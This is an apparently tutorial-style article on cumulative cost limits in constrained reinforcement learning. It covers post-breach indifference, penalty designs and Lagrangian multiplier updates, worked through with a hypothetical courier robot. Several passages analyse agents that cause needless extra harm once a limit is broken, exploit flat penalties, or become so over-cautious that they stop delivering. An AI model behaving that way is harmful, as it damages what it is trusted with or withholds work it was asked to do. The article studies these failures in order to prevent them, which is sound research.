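# Indifference to further harm after a cumulative cost limit has been broken

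## Cumulative cost limits and what it means to break one

A cumulative cost limit caps the total harm, risk or spending that an agent may accumulate over a whole task. It suits work in which some harm, risk or spending is acceptable and no single step needs to be banned. For example, a delivery robot may scuff a few parcels, and a program that rents computing time may spend money, as long as the total stays under the limit. If the total passes the limit partway through the task, usually nothing the agent does afterwards can bring it back under. Under some ways of writing the agent's goal, further harm then has no effect on what the agent prefers, which is called post-breach indifference. Whether this happens depends on what exactly the limit restricts, and researchers have written such limits in several ways that are easy to confuse.

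### States, actions, rewards and costs

Most work on these limits is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving scores. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the present that affects what can happen next (for a delivery robot, its position, its load and the time). The agent picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. This move may be random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, and an episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average total over all the episodes the policy could produce.

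A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at each step, the cost, and a limit $d$ on the total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an ordinary decision process with a set of constraint parameters bolted on, a formulation that goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and the episode $\tau$ lasts $T$ steps, the total is

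$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t .$$

The agent must then maximise expected reward using only policies that respect the limit on $C(\tau)$. For example, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study simulated running robots that incur a cost of 1 for every step they spend above a set speed. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and $d$ is 25.

Reward and cost are kept separate because nobody has specified how much reward one unit of damage is worth. A designer who knew that exchange rate could subtract damage from reward and would not need a limit. The limit substitutes for the rate, so it matters a great deal how the formulation weighs further damage against reward once the agent has passed $d$.

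### Four kinds of limit

"Respecting the limit" can mean at least four things. The most common is an expected-cost limit, which restricts the average over episodes:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[C(\tau)\right] \le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy. This version is popular in large part because it is convenient. Average cost follows the same arithmetic as average reward, so a solver can subtract cost from reward using an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and reuse the ordinary methods.

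A chance limit restricts how often episodes go over. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use a version that gives later costs less weight. Without that weighting it reads

$$\Pr_\pi\left(C(\tau) > d\right) \le \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated probability, say 0.05. Lu and Yi prefer it to the average because an expected-cost limit does not directly control the probability of rare, very costly episodes.

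An almost-sure limit tolerates no such episodes at all:

$$\Pr_\pi\left(C(\tau) \le d\right) = 1 .$$

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, where each step either causes damage or does not, and a fixed number of damaging steps is allowed per episode.

An anytime limit applies to the running total at every step and not just to the final sum:

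$$\Pr_\pi\left(\sum_{t=0}^{k} c_t \le d \ \text{ for every step } k\right) = 1 .$$

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, motivate it with a vehicle's fuel tank: "a car cannot run on expected or future gas".

An almost-sure limit is a chance limit with $\delta$ set to zero, and any policy that meets it also meets the expected-cost limit. When $\delta$ is above zero, neither the chance limit nor the expected-cost limit implies the other. Suppose $d$ is 10. A policy that costs 11 in 80% of episodes and nothing in the rest meets the expected-cost limit because its average is 8.8, but it breaks a 5% chance limit. A policy that costs 5,000 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest meets the 5% chance limit, but its average of 50 breaks the expected-cost limit.

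A strict enough limit on the average cost also guarantees the chance limit, provided costs are never negative. The probability of exceeding $d$ is then at most the expected cost divided by $d$ (Markov's inequality), so an average of at most $\delta d$ is enough. But with $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that means an average of at most 0.5, which leaves most of the allowance unused. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for robots that must stay inside a safe region with high probability. They find that a suitable choice of cost makes an expected-cost limit imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

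The stricter limits are also harder to compute with. McMahan (2024) notes in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that linear programming can efficiently find optimal randomised policies under an expected-cost limit. Finding an optimal policy under an anytime limit is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. Each step can offer one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. McMahan and Zhu use this correspondence to show that exact solution is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. A designer who cares about every single episode may therefore still end up limiting the average cost, for computational reasons unrelated to safety.

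### Why a breach is usually permanent

The breach is the moment when an episode's running total passes $d$. If no cost is ever negative, the running total never falls, so after the breach it stays above $d$ until the episode ends, whatever the agent does. The almost-sure and anytime limits are also equivalent in this case, because the final total is the highest total and checking it at the end catches any earlier breach.

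The whole argument depends on whether costs can be negative. McMahan and Zhu allow negative costs in order to represent refuelling stations, with the tank's capacity as the limit. If a car with a 40-litre tank burns 30 litres, then 15, then takes on 20, its running total goes 30, 45, 25. The trip ends well under 40 and satisfies a limit on the final total, but the car ran out of fuel on the second leg. Refuelling can therefore bring the final total back under the limit, but it can't undo a breach of the anytime limit. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (2021), which covers battery-powered agents, models this by replacing a level below zero with a special "depleted" symbol, which stays at every later step in the paper's example run.

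Budgets that recover also change what an agent can do when it is nearly out. In the usual models of resource allocation, every action drains the budget, and an agent that has exhausted it can only idle. Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, study a setting in which idling restores a guaranteed amount per round, so an agent that runs low can wait and then resume. Fuel, memory and stock can be replenished, but harm mostly cannot be undone, since ten gentle deliveries do not repair a crushed parcel. Costs from here on are therefore non-negative unless stated otherwise.

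### Two things called "violation"

Papers on CMDPs use "violation" both for a policy whose average cost is too high and for a single episode that has passed the limit. Tetteh and Fleming give an example of a policy that commits only the second kind of violation. With $d = 25$, the policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, so it satisfies its expected-cost limit, but ten episodes end at four times $d$. They also measured a large gap between average and worst-case costs on a simulated navigation task, where a standard algorithm, constrained policy optimization, had an average cost of 19 overall and 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

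Conversely, the policy described earlier violates an expected-cost limit of 10 because one episode in a hundred has a cost of 5,000, even though the other 99% stay well below 10.

Three measures account for violations in individual episodes. The violation rate is the share of episodes that end above the limit, and the overrun is how far above it such an episode ends. Excess cost is the average amount above the limit across all episodes, counting those within it as zero. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the violation rate is 10%, the overrun is 75, and the excess cost is 7.5. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, also separate how often a method exceeds its budget, and by how much, from whether its average complies.

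An agent's running total can pass $d$ partway through an episode even when its policy fully complies with an expected-cost limit, because compliance depends on the cost of all the other episodes as well. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. It defines safety as a limit on expected accumulated cost and adds that this is not a guarantee for every realised trajectory.

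Learning theorists also use "violation" to mean a total accumulated over an entire training run. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add up signed amounts, so a stretch of over-compliance cancels an earlier excess. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) counts only the positive excesses, so nothing cancels. A reported violation of zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sum was used.

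### Remaining budget and infeasible states

The remaining budget $z$ is the limit minus the cost incurred so far. It starts at $d$ and drops by the cost of each step:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t .$$

A negative $z$ means that the episode has breached its limit, and the size of the negative number is the overrun to date.

Under an almost-sure limit, the agent needs this number to act well. Castellano and colleagues show why with a small example. An agent can go left, which earns reward and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. The best plan is to go left exactly as many times as the limit allows and then go right. A policy that depends only on the state cannot do this, because the state is the same each time. If it goes left with positive probability, it may go left too many times, so the only such policy that is sure to stay within the limit goes right at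 once and earns the least reward. If $z$ is added to the state, the policy can go left until it reaches the limit and then go right.

Not all designers let $z$ keep falling below zero. Kwon and colleagues stop their counter at zero, and Lu and Yi replace any exhausted budget with a single failure value of −1. That single value is enough for Lu and Yi's purpose, which is to compute the probability of exceeding $d$. But a counter that stops at zero has the same value for an agent 2 units over as for one 52 units over. An agent with only the counter could not distinguish these cases, though Kwon and colleagues' agent could in principle, because it also sees the past costs.

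A state can be hopeless before any breach. Suppose a robot has used 8 units of a limit of 10, and the only way on is a step that costs 5. Its remaining budget is 2, still positive, and it has broken nothing. Yet no choice open to it can keep the total at or below 10. A state together with a remaining budget is infeasible when no policy can keep the total cost within the limit from there. If $m(s)$ is the least further cost the agent can be sure of not exceeding from state $s$, the state is infeasible when

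$$m(s) > z .$$

After a breach, $z$ is negative but $m(s)$ cannot be, so every state is infeasible. A state can also be infeasible before a breach. For the 8-of-10 robot, $z$ is 2 and $m(s)$ is at least 5, so its state is infeasible even though it has not yet broken the limit.

Castellano and colleagues compute the corresponding quantity for each action, its minimal budget, by working backwards. For each state that might follow, they add the damage the step could cause to the smallest minimal budget among the actions available in that state. The largest of these sums is the action's minimal budget. An agent that only takes actions with a minimal budget of at most $z$ never breaks the limit.

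When costs are random, whether a state is feasible depends on the kind of limit. Say the robot has 2 units left and must pass a gate that costs 5 units one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. Under an almost-sure limit this state is infeasible, because the gate might cost 5. But the expected further cost is 0.05. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses expected-cost limits and counts a state as safe when its least expected future cost is within the budget, so this state passes. If the gate then costs 5, the robot ends 3 units over budget.

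### A courier robot over its limit

A hypothetical courier robot has a damage limit of 10 units for the day. It has already caused 12, so its remaining budget is −2. It has ten deliveries left, and for each one it can take a careful route, which earns a reward of 1 and causes no damage, or a rough route, which earns a reward of 2 and causes 5 units of damage.

| Plan for the ten deliveries | Reward still to come | Total damage for the day | Overrun |
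|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Five careful, five rough | 15 | 37 | 27 |
| All rough | 20 | 62 | 52 |

No plan can bring the robot's total damage back down to 10. But unlike the robot facing an unavoidable step, the courier can avoid all further damage by giving up one unit of reward per delivery. Whoever set the limit presumably did so because damage is bad, and 62 units are much worse than 12. Which route the robot takes now that the limit is broken depends on the marginal price of cost, which is how much its objective falls when it causes one more unit of damage.

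## Why further cost can stop mattering after the limit is broken

A common way to enforce a cost limit is to subtract a penalty that depends on the total cost. If $R(\tau)$ is an episode's total reward and $C(\tau)$ its total cost, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$R(\tau) - \Phi\big(C(\tau)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ converts total cost into a penalty. The marginal price of cost is the slope of $\Phi$. Before a breach, a jump in $\Phi$ at the limit $d$ can keep the agent careful even if $\Phi$ is flat everywhere else. After the breach the agent has incurred that jump whatever it does next, so only the slope beyond $d$ can still influence it. If the slope there is zero, $\Phi$ is a flat penalty, and a small breach costs the agent exactly as much as a large one.

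The courier robot is already 2 units over its limit of 10, with ten deliveries left. If each unit of damage beyond the limit carries a penalty of $p$, a rough delivery earns 1 more unit of reward than a careful one but incurs $5p$ more in penalties, so the courier prefers the careful route only when $p$ is above 0.2.

The designer set a limit to avoid deciding how much weight to give damage, but the objective may give further damage a weight of zero by default once the limit is broken.

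### The courier under five penalties

Five common penalties give the courier quite different incentives. The scores below use a one-off constant of 100, a replacement reward of −1 per delivery and a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5 per unit of damage. They omit the reward from earlier in the day, which is the same for both plans.

| Penalty | All careful | All rough | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite penalty for any total above 10 | −∞ | −∞ | Neither |
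| Constant that replaces the reward of every later delivery | −10 | −10 | Neither |
| One-off constant | 10 − 100 = −90 | 20 − 100 = −80 | Rough |
| Price on all damage | 10 − 6 = 4 | 20 − 31 = −11 | Careful |
| Price on damage above 10 only | 10 − 1 = 9 | 20 − 26 = −6 | Careful |

With the infinite penalty, every plan that ends above the limit scores minus infinity, so 50 more units of damage don't change the score. Adding a small finite penalty for damage would not help, because subtracting a finite number from minus infinity still gives minus infinity.

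The replacement constant removes the courier's later reward as well as penalising the courier, so it does not quite fit the formula $R - \Phi(C)$. Sauté RL, a method for training agents under cost limits, replaces the reward with a constant like this. The two plans tie here only because they take the same number of steps. If a careful delivery took two steps and a rough one took one, a constant of −1 per step would give the careful plan −20 and the rough plan −10, so the courier would drive roughly to finish sooner.

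The one-off constant leaves later reward in place, so the rough plan wins by 20 to 10 before the constant is subtracted and by the same margin afterwards. Even a constant of a million wouldn't change this, because its size matters only earlier in the day, before the limit is broken. A courier starting with no damage and ten deliveries can take two rough routes without passing 10, for a reward of 12. If it takes all ten roughly, it gets 20 minus the constant, so any constant above 8 keeps it within the limit. If the constant is below 8, the courier breaches the limit and has no reason to stop at three rough deliveries, because the third incurs the whole penalty and the remaining seven add no further penalty.

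Some designers penalize any breach of a limit by a fixed amount. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes earlier work by Asghari, Biglari and Hsu on scheduling bridge maintenance, in which the agents lose a fixed amount whenever they exceed the annual budget. The penalty is the same whether they overspend by one dollar or a million, so once they are over budget, further spending that year adds no penalty unless something else in the reward discourages it.

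Under either of the last two penalties, the courier prefers the careful plan when $\lambda$ is above 0.2. If the penalty applies to all damage, the careful plan scores $10 - 12\lambda$ and the rough plan scores $20 - 62\lambda$. If it applies only to damage above the limit, the scores are $10 - 2\lambda$ and $20 - 52\lambda$. The threshold is the same because the rough plan is penalized for 50 more units of damage than the careful plan in both cases.

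Penalizing all damage and penalizing only damage above the limit lead to different behavior before the limit is broken. A courier that starts with no damage and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ per unit on all damage makes every delivery carefully, because each rough one gains 1 and incurs a penalty of 2.5. It leaves its whole allowance of 10 units unused. If the penalty applies only to damage above 10 units, the same courier takes two rough routes and then switches to careful ones, as the limit was meant to allow.

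A penalty can also combine a jump at the limit with a slope beyond it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the agent's state and applies no penalty while that cost is within the limit. At the step that crosses the limit, the agent receives a penalty of $\lambda$ times all the cost accumulated so far, and after that it receives a penalty of $\lambda$ times each further cost. With a limit of 10 and $\lambda = 0.5$, going from 10 units of cost to 11 adds a penalty of 5.5, and each unit after that adds 0.5. The jump discourages the agent from crossing the limit, and the slope still gives it a reason to limit further cost if it does cross.

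A flat penalty is sometimes right, because in some cases all the harm happens when the limit is reached. If the cost is stress on a part that snaps at a known load, more stress on the broken part does no further harm. Similarly, a car with an empty tank cannot burn more fuel. But each crushed parcel is a separate loss, and a flat penalty ignores every one after the eleventh.

### Ties, free harm and problems with no solution

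The infinite penalty and the replacement constant both produce a tie. The courier has no reason to cause or avoid more damage, and the objective does not determine which route it takes. With the one-off constant, further damage adds no penalty but reward still counts. The courier is indifferent to the damage itself but prefers the plan that earns more reward, which here is the most destructive one. This is usually worse than a tie, because it gives the agent a reason to take the rough route whenever that route earns even slightly more reward.

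A third possibility arises if the designer keeps the limit as a strict requirement instead of turning it into a penalty. The courier must then choose the best plan among those that keep the day's damage at or below 10, but no such plan exists. McMahan and Zhu assign a value of minus infinity to a problem with no permissible policy, and their algorithm returns "Infeasible" instead of a policy. The courier still has to do something with its ten parcels, but the optimisation problem no longer specifies what.

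Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation also produces a tie. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, points out that two violations then count for no more than one, because $n \times 0$ and $n \times 0 \times 0$ are both zero. Multiplying by zero also raises any negative reward to zero. If the courier would lose 3 units of reward for a late delivery, it can avoid that loss by committing a violation at the same time. A factor between 0 and 1 would distinguish one violation from two, but it would still shrink negative rewards towards zero. Alcaraz's own agent estimates expected violations separately from the reward.

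Further harm has also gone unpenalized in experiments on side effects, where the penalty is for changing the environment and there is no cumulative limit. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines a penalty based on whether the agent could still return the world to a baseline state, such as its starting state. In its simplest form, the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase brings the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

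One test used a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, from which nothing can retrieve it. A slightly longer path pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it back. Both pushes count as irreversible, because even after moving the box back the agent ends up on the other side of it. The penalty is therefore the same for both paths, and the shorter one scores higher because it takes fewer moves.

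Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for the penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best. On a scale where 0 means the box ends in the corner and 1 means the agent takes the safe path, the agent scored 0 with every baseline tested. A second penalty, which measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach, is larger for the corner than for the sideways push, and with it the agent scored close to 1. The result shows that increasing a penalty's weight does not make up for its failure to grow with further harm. The grid is a deliberately simple one from an existing test suite, AI Safety Gridworlds, so how often the fault arises elsewhere remains unknown from this test.

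The same problem arises in the economics of punishment. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974; first published 1970) observed that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal $5,000, and that executing people for minor assault removes any extra deterrent to murder. "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence", he wrote. In *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, Shavell (1989; journal version 1992) showed that when people choose among several harmful acts, all with the same chance of being caught, it can be best to make sanctions rise more steeply with harm, because this steers those who will offend anyway towards less harmful acts. If the authorities can set enforcement separately for each act, equal sanctions are best. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, concluded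 that some very minor acts should be legal, much as a penalty on excess damage exempts the first 10 units. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* offers some supporting evidence from US prisons, finding that steeper sanctions went with less harmful crimes, though other differences between states could contribute to this association. After its breach, the courier is like Shavell's undeterred offender, except that its designer can directly set the penalty for each further unit of damage.

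### Indifference before the breach

An agent can become indifferent to further harm while its total is still below the limit. Suppose the robot that has used 8 of its 10 units, and cannot avoid a step that adds 5, first has ten deliveries to make on the same terms as the courier. It ends the day at 13 units if it makes them all carefully and at 63 if it makes them all roughly. The same one-off constant applies either way, so the rough plan again wins by 10. The robot prefers that plan from the start, while its total is still 8, because its state is already infeasible.

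A penalty on each unit of damage above the limit has the opposite effect. The careful plan has an excess of 3 and the rough plan an excess of 53, so the penalty covers all 50 units of avoidable damage even though the robot's running total starts at 8. The robot prefers the careful plan when $\lambda$ is above 0.2, as before.

Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, state the general version for infinite penalties. They add an infinite cost for leaving $\mathbb{F}$, the set of permitted states and actions. $\mathbb{F}$ contains a set $\mathbb{G}$, usually smaller, from which some policy can stay within bounds forever, whatever random events occur. Outside $\mathbb{G}$, the best achievable cost is infinite for every action, so all actions tie, even if the agent is still inside $\mathbb{F}$ and has broken no rule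 yet. Their numerical example, a battery that must keep its charge between empty and full, uses high but finite penalties.

With random costs, an infinite penalty for a breach can remove all reason for care even when the unavoidable risk is small. Suppose a robot has 2 units left under its cost limit, ten deliveries to make, and then a gate it must pass that costs 5 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. Even the careful plan has a 1% chance of a breach, so its expected score is minus infinity. The all-rough plan, which breaches for certain on the first delivery, has the same score, so the robot is indifferent between them. A finite penalty of 100, though less severe, makes the robot drive carefully, because the careful plan then scores $10 - 1 = 9$ and the all-rough plan scores $20 - 100 = -80$.

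A finite constant has its own defect when the agent is unsure whether it can stay within the limit. Suppose a robot with 2 units left must choose between two roads that earn the same reward:

| Road | Possible damage | Expected damage | Chance of a breach | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 units (60%) or 1 unit (40%) | 2.2 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Gamble | 50 units (50%) or none (50%) | 25 | 50% | 24 |

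A one-off constant penalty depends only on whether the limit is broken, so going 1 unit over counts as much as going 48 units over. The robot therefore takes the gamble, accepting more than ten times the expected damage to make a breach 10 percentage points less likely. If each unit of damage above the limit carries a penalty instead, however small, the robot takes the steady road, because that road's expected excess is 0.6 units, against 24 for the gamble.

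A policy can deliberately exceed a cost limit even without a flat penalty. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) describe a rover that must cross a cave through one of two tunnels, with a limit of 5 on its expected cost. Rocky ground damages the wheels and costs 10. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, while tunnel B is clear. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a report of clear ground. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is exactly 5, and the optimal policy takes tunnel A even when the sensor reports rocks and the rover could use tunnel B instead.

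Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". It resembles free harm, but cost still affects the rover's choices in every branch. If the expected cost after a report of rocks were 9, the average would be 5.5 and the policy would no longer be allowed. The rover takes the damage because a low-cost branch offsets it in the average. Replacing a flat penalty with a sloping one would not remove that incentive.

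### What a trained network does

The objective determines which plans are best, but a neural network trained on it may behave differently. Many training methods raise the probability of an action in proportion to how much better it turned out than the average. If rough and careful deliveries score the same after a breach, neither does better than the average except by chance, so post-breach experience doesn't consistently make the network more likely to choose either.

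After the limit is broken, the network's behaviour depends largely on what it learned in other states, because it uses the same weights in every state. A courier that has learned to drive more carefully as its remaining budget shrinks may keep driving carefully when the budget is negative, even though the objective doesn't reward it for doing so. A budget counter that stops at zero could strengthen this habit, because its reading stays the same after the breach.

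Other details of training can settle the tie differently. Some algorithms add a bonus for varied behaviour. If that bonus is the only thing that distinguishes the two routes, it pushes the courier towards choosing each route half the time, which means about five more rough deliveries and 37 units of damage for the day. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value will break the tie according to small errors in its estimates, so it could end up driving roughly every time even though this earns no more reward.

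In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, set in a grid representing a sushi restaurant, the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks a customer's dish off the conveyor belt. The belt moves regardless, so the agent can never return to the starting state, and a penalty for making that state unreachable stays at its maximum throughout. Although the penalty was the same either way, the agent left the dish alone, much as it mostly did with no penalty at all. In the box grid, where causing harm saved moves, the agent took the harmful path every time under a penalty that likewise didn't distinguish harmful from harmless paths.

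When further harm adds no penalty but reward still counts, training gives the network a signal favouring the rough route. The network learns this preference more strongly the more often it trains in post-breach states. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* notes that agents trained with fixed penalties do much of their exploring in infeasible regions, so they may get plenty of practice there. If an agent later learns to stay within its limit, it rarely experiences new breaches. Its behaviour after a breach may then reflect an early stage of training, or habits from ordinary operation, more than the final objective.

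## Lagrangian methods under limits on averages, probabilities and tails

A penalty on every unit of damage kept the courier careful after its breach. Lagrangian methods, probably the most common way to train an agent under an expected-cost limit, use such a penalty, but the training algorithm sets its size rather than the designer. The algorithm raises the penalty per unit while the policy's average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below.

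### The same price before and after the breach

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost. The Lagrangian turns the limit $J_C(\pi) \le d$ into a charge:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The agent looks for the policy that maximises this, while the algorithm looks for the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimises it. Both totals are sums over steps, so

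$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(r_t - \lambda c_t\big)\right] + \lambda d .$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so for a given $\lambda$ the agent faces an ordinary problem with a reward of $r - \lambda c$ at each step. One more unit of cost lowers the objective by $\lambda$ whether the episode's total is 3 or 300. Costs already incurred are constant, so they don't affect which remaining plan is best.

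The standard method therefore doesn't become indifferent to damage after a breach. It doesn't become more careful either, because its policy usually depends only on the current state and not on the running total. Suppose a courier starts the day with no damage, ten deliveries and an expected-cost limit of 10. The Lagrange multiplier that solves this problem is 0.2, at which a rough delivery is worth $2 - 1 = 1$, the same as a careful one. A policy that takes the rough route with probability 0.2 each time has an average cost of 10 and earns 12, the most any policy can earn under the limit. It exceeds 10 units on about 32% of days, and after the third rough delivery it still takes the rough route one time in five. Damage still affects the courier's choices. If a rough route caused 6 units instead of 5, it would be worth only 0.8 with the same multiplier, and the courier would always drive carefully.

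### When the price is zero or too low

After each batch of episodes, the usual algorithm moves $\lambda$ by a step size $k$ times the excess of the average cost over the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + k\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as "a learned price of constraint violation". Strictly, $\lambda$ multiplies all cost, including cost within the limit. But because the algorithm learns $\lambda$ from average costs in training, it can settle at a value that gives the agent no reason to avoid further harm after a breach.

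This happens when the limit was slack in training. Suppose the courier trains in a district where a rough route causes half a unit of damage. Ten rough deliveries cause 5 units, which is under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the courier learns to drive roughly everywhere. If its owner then moves it to a district where a rough route causes 5 units, it passes the limit on the third delivery and keeps driving roughly, because $\lambda$ was already zero before the breach.

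One remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ after training. Kwon and colleagues do this with A-Lag, which leaves the trained network unchanged but makes actions less likely the higher their immediate cost, as estimated by a second predictor and scaled by $\lambda$. The multiplier starts at zero in each deployment and changes only between episodes. An episode that exceeds its cost limit halfway through therefore continues with the same $\lambda$, and the first episode has no explicit cost penalty. $\lambda$ rises after episodes that exceed the limit, making the agent more cautious in later ones, and falls after a run of low-cost episodes, possibly to zero. Compared with the same kind of model without this adjustment, A-Lag had a lower mean cost in all five test environments and a lower mean final return in four.

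Kwon and colleagues also cap $\lambda$ at a value they choose in advance on training tasks. The cap is harmless if it exceeds the extra reward the agent can gain per unit of damage, which is 0.2 for the courier. With a cap of 0.15, a rough delivery is always worth at least $2 - 0.75 = 1.25$, so the courier drives roughly both before and after a breach. Each unit of damage is still penalized by 0.15, so the courier isn't quite indifferent after the breach, but the parcels suffer as much damage as if it were. Other implementations set no cap. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), for example, adds warnings from an image-and-text model to the multiplier update and leaves $\lambda$ uncapped. Without a cap, $\lambda$ can always become large enough to change the agent's behavior, but it never stops growing when the limit is out of reach.

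### Re-solving the problem with a negative budget

Suppose the courier has caused 12 units of damage against a limit of 10, and its operator retrains it for the ten remaining deliveries with the remaining budget, −2, as the new limit. No policy can satisfy this limit, because future damage cannot be negative. With $\lambda$ starting at zero and a step size of 0.05, the updates go as follows.

| Update | λ before | Courier's best plan | Damage still to come | Excess over −2 | λ after |
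|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All rough | 50 | 52 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | All careful | 0 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | All careful | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 75 | 9.9 | All careful | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The first update already raises $\lambda$ far above 0.2, and the courier becomes careful. It cannot reduce the excess below 2, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 at every later update without end. For a given $\lambda$, the highest value of the Lagrangian the courier can achieve is the larger of $20 - 52\lambda$ and $10 - 2\lambda$. Both fall without limit as $\lambda$ grows, so there is no minimum for the updates to reach.

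The result is over-caution, the opposite of post-breach indifference. This does no harm in the example as it stands, because the careful route causes no damage. But suppose each careful delivery has a 1% chance of causing one unit of damage, and the courier can also skip a delivery for zero reward. A careful delivery is then worth $1 - 0.01\lambda$. After a little over 900 updates, $\lambda$ passes 100 and the courier stops delivering. It is still over its limit, and it gives up 10 units of reward to avoid an expected 0.1 units of damage.

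An algorithm that solved for $\lambda$ exactly would get there at once. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy with average cost $c$ and limit $d$, the algorithm minimises $\lambda(d - c)$, which is linear in $\lambda$. The minimum is at zero if $c$ is below the limit and at the highest permitted value of $\lambda$ if $c$ is above it. The paper's method adds a quadratic term to smooth this response. In the simplest version, adding $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\lambda^2$ puts the minimum at $(c - d)/\rho$ when the policy is over the limit. An unavoidable excess of 2 would then hold $\lambda$ at $2/\rho$ instead of sending it to infinity. However, the designer would have to choose $\rho$, which partly sets the exchange rate between reward and cost that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

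### PID control of the multiplier

The ordinary update also has trouble when the limit is attainable. In Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the authors observed that costs overshot the limit or oscillated around it in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. They traced this to the update rule. Because $\lambda$ accumulates past excesses, it is still high when the cost has already fallen below the limit, and still low when the cost climbs again. Engineers call this integral control, and they often add two more terms to steady it. Stooke and colleagues did the same:

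$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, \partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the accumulated excess (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, which counts as zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative (PID) terms. The proportional term damped the oscillations across a wide range of settings, and the derivative term removed the overshoot by reacting while costs were still rising. Increasing $K_I$ alone also suppressed the oscillations, but $\lambda$ then swung between extremes, which reduced the reward.

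None of this changes the courier's situation after its breach. With $K_P = K_I = 0.05$ and no derivative term, $\lambda$ jumps to 5.2, drops to 2.8, and then climbs by 0.1 per update as before, because the integral term still accumulates the excess of 2 that no policy can remove. Stooke and colleagues also divide the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$ to keep training stable, so reward has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 9% at $\lambda = 10$. As $\lambda$ grows, the agent ends up minimising cost alone.

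Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID control depends too much on well-chosen constants. Their alternative estimates and corrects for disturbances that shift costs during training, and gradually tightens the limit from the policy's current cost down to $d$. It cut violation rates by up to 74% on standard benchmarks. But it keeps an integral term, so an unattainable limit would also drive its multiplier up.

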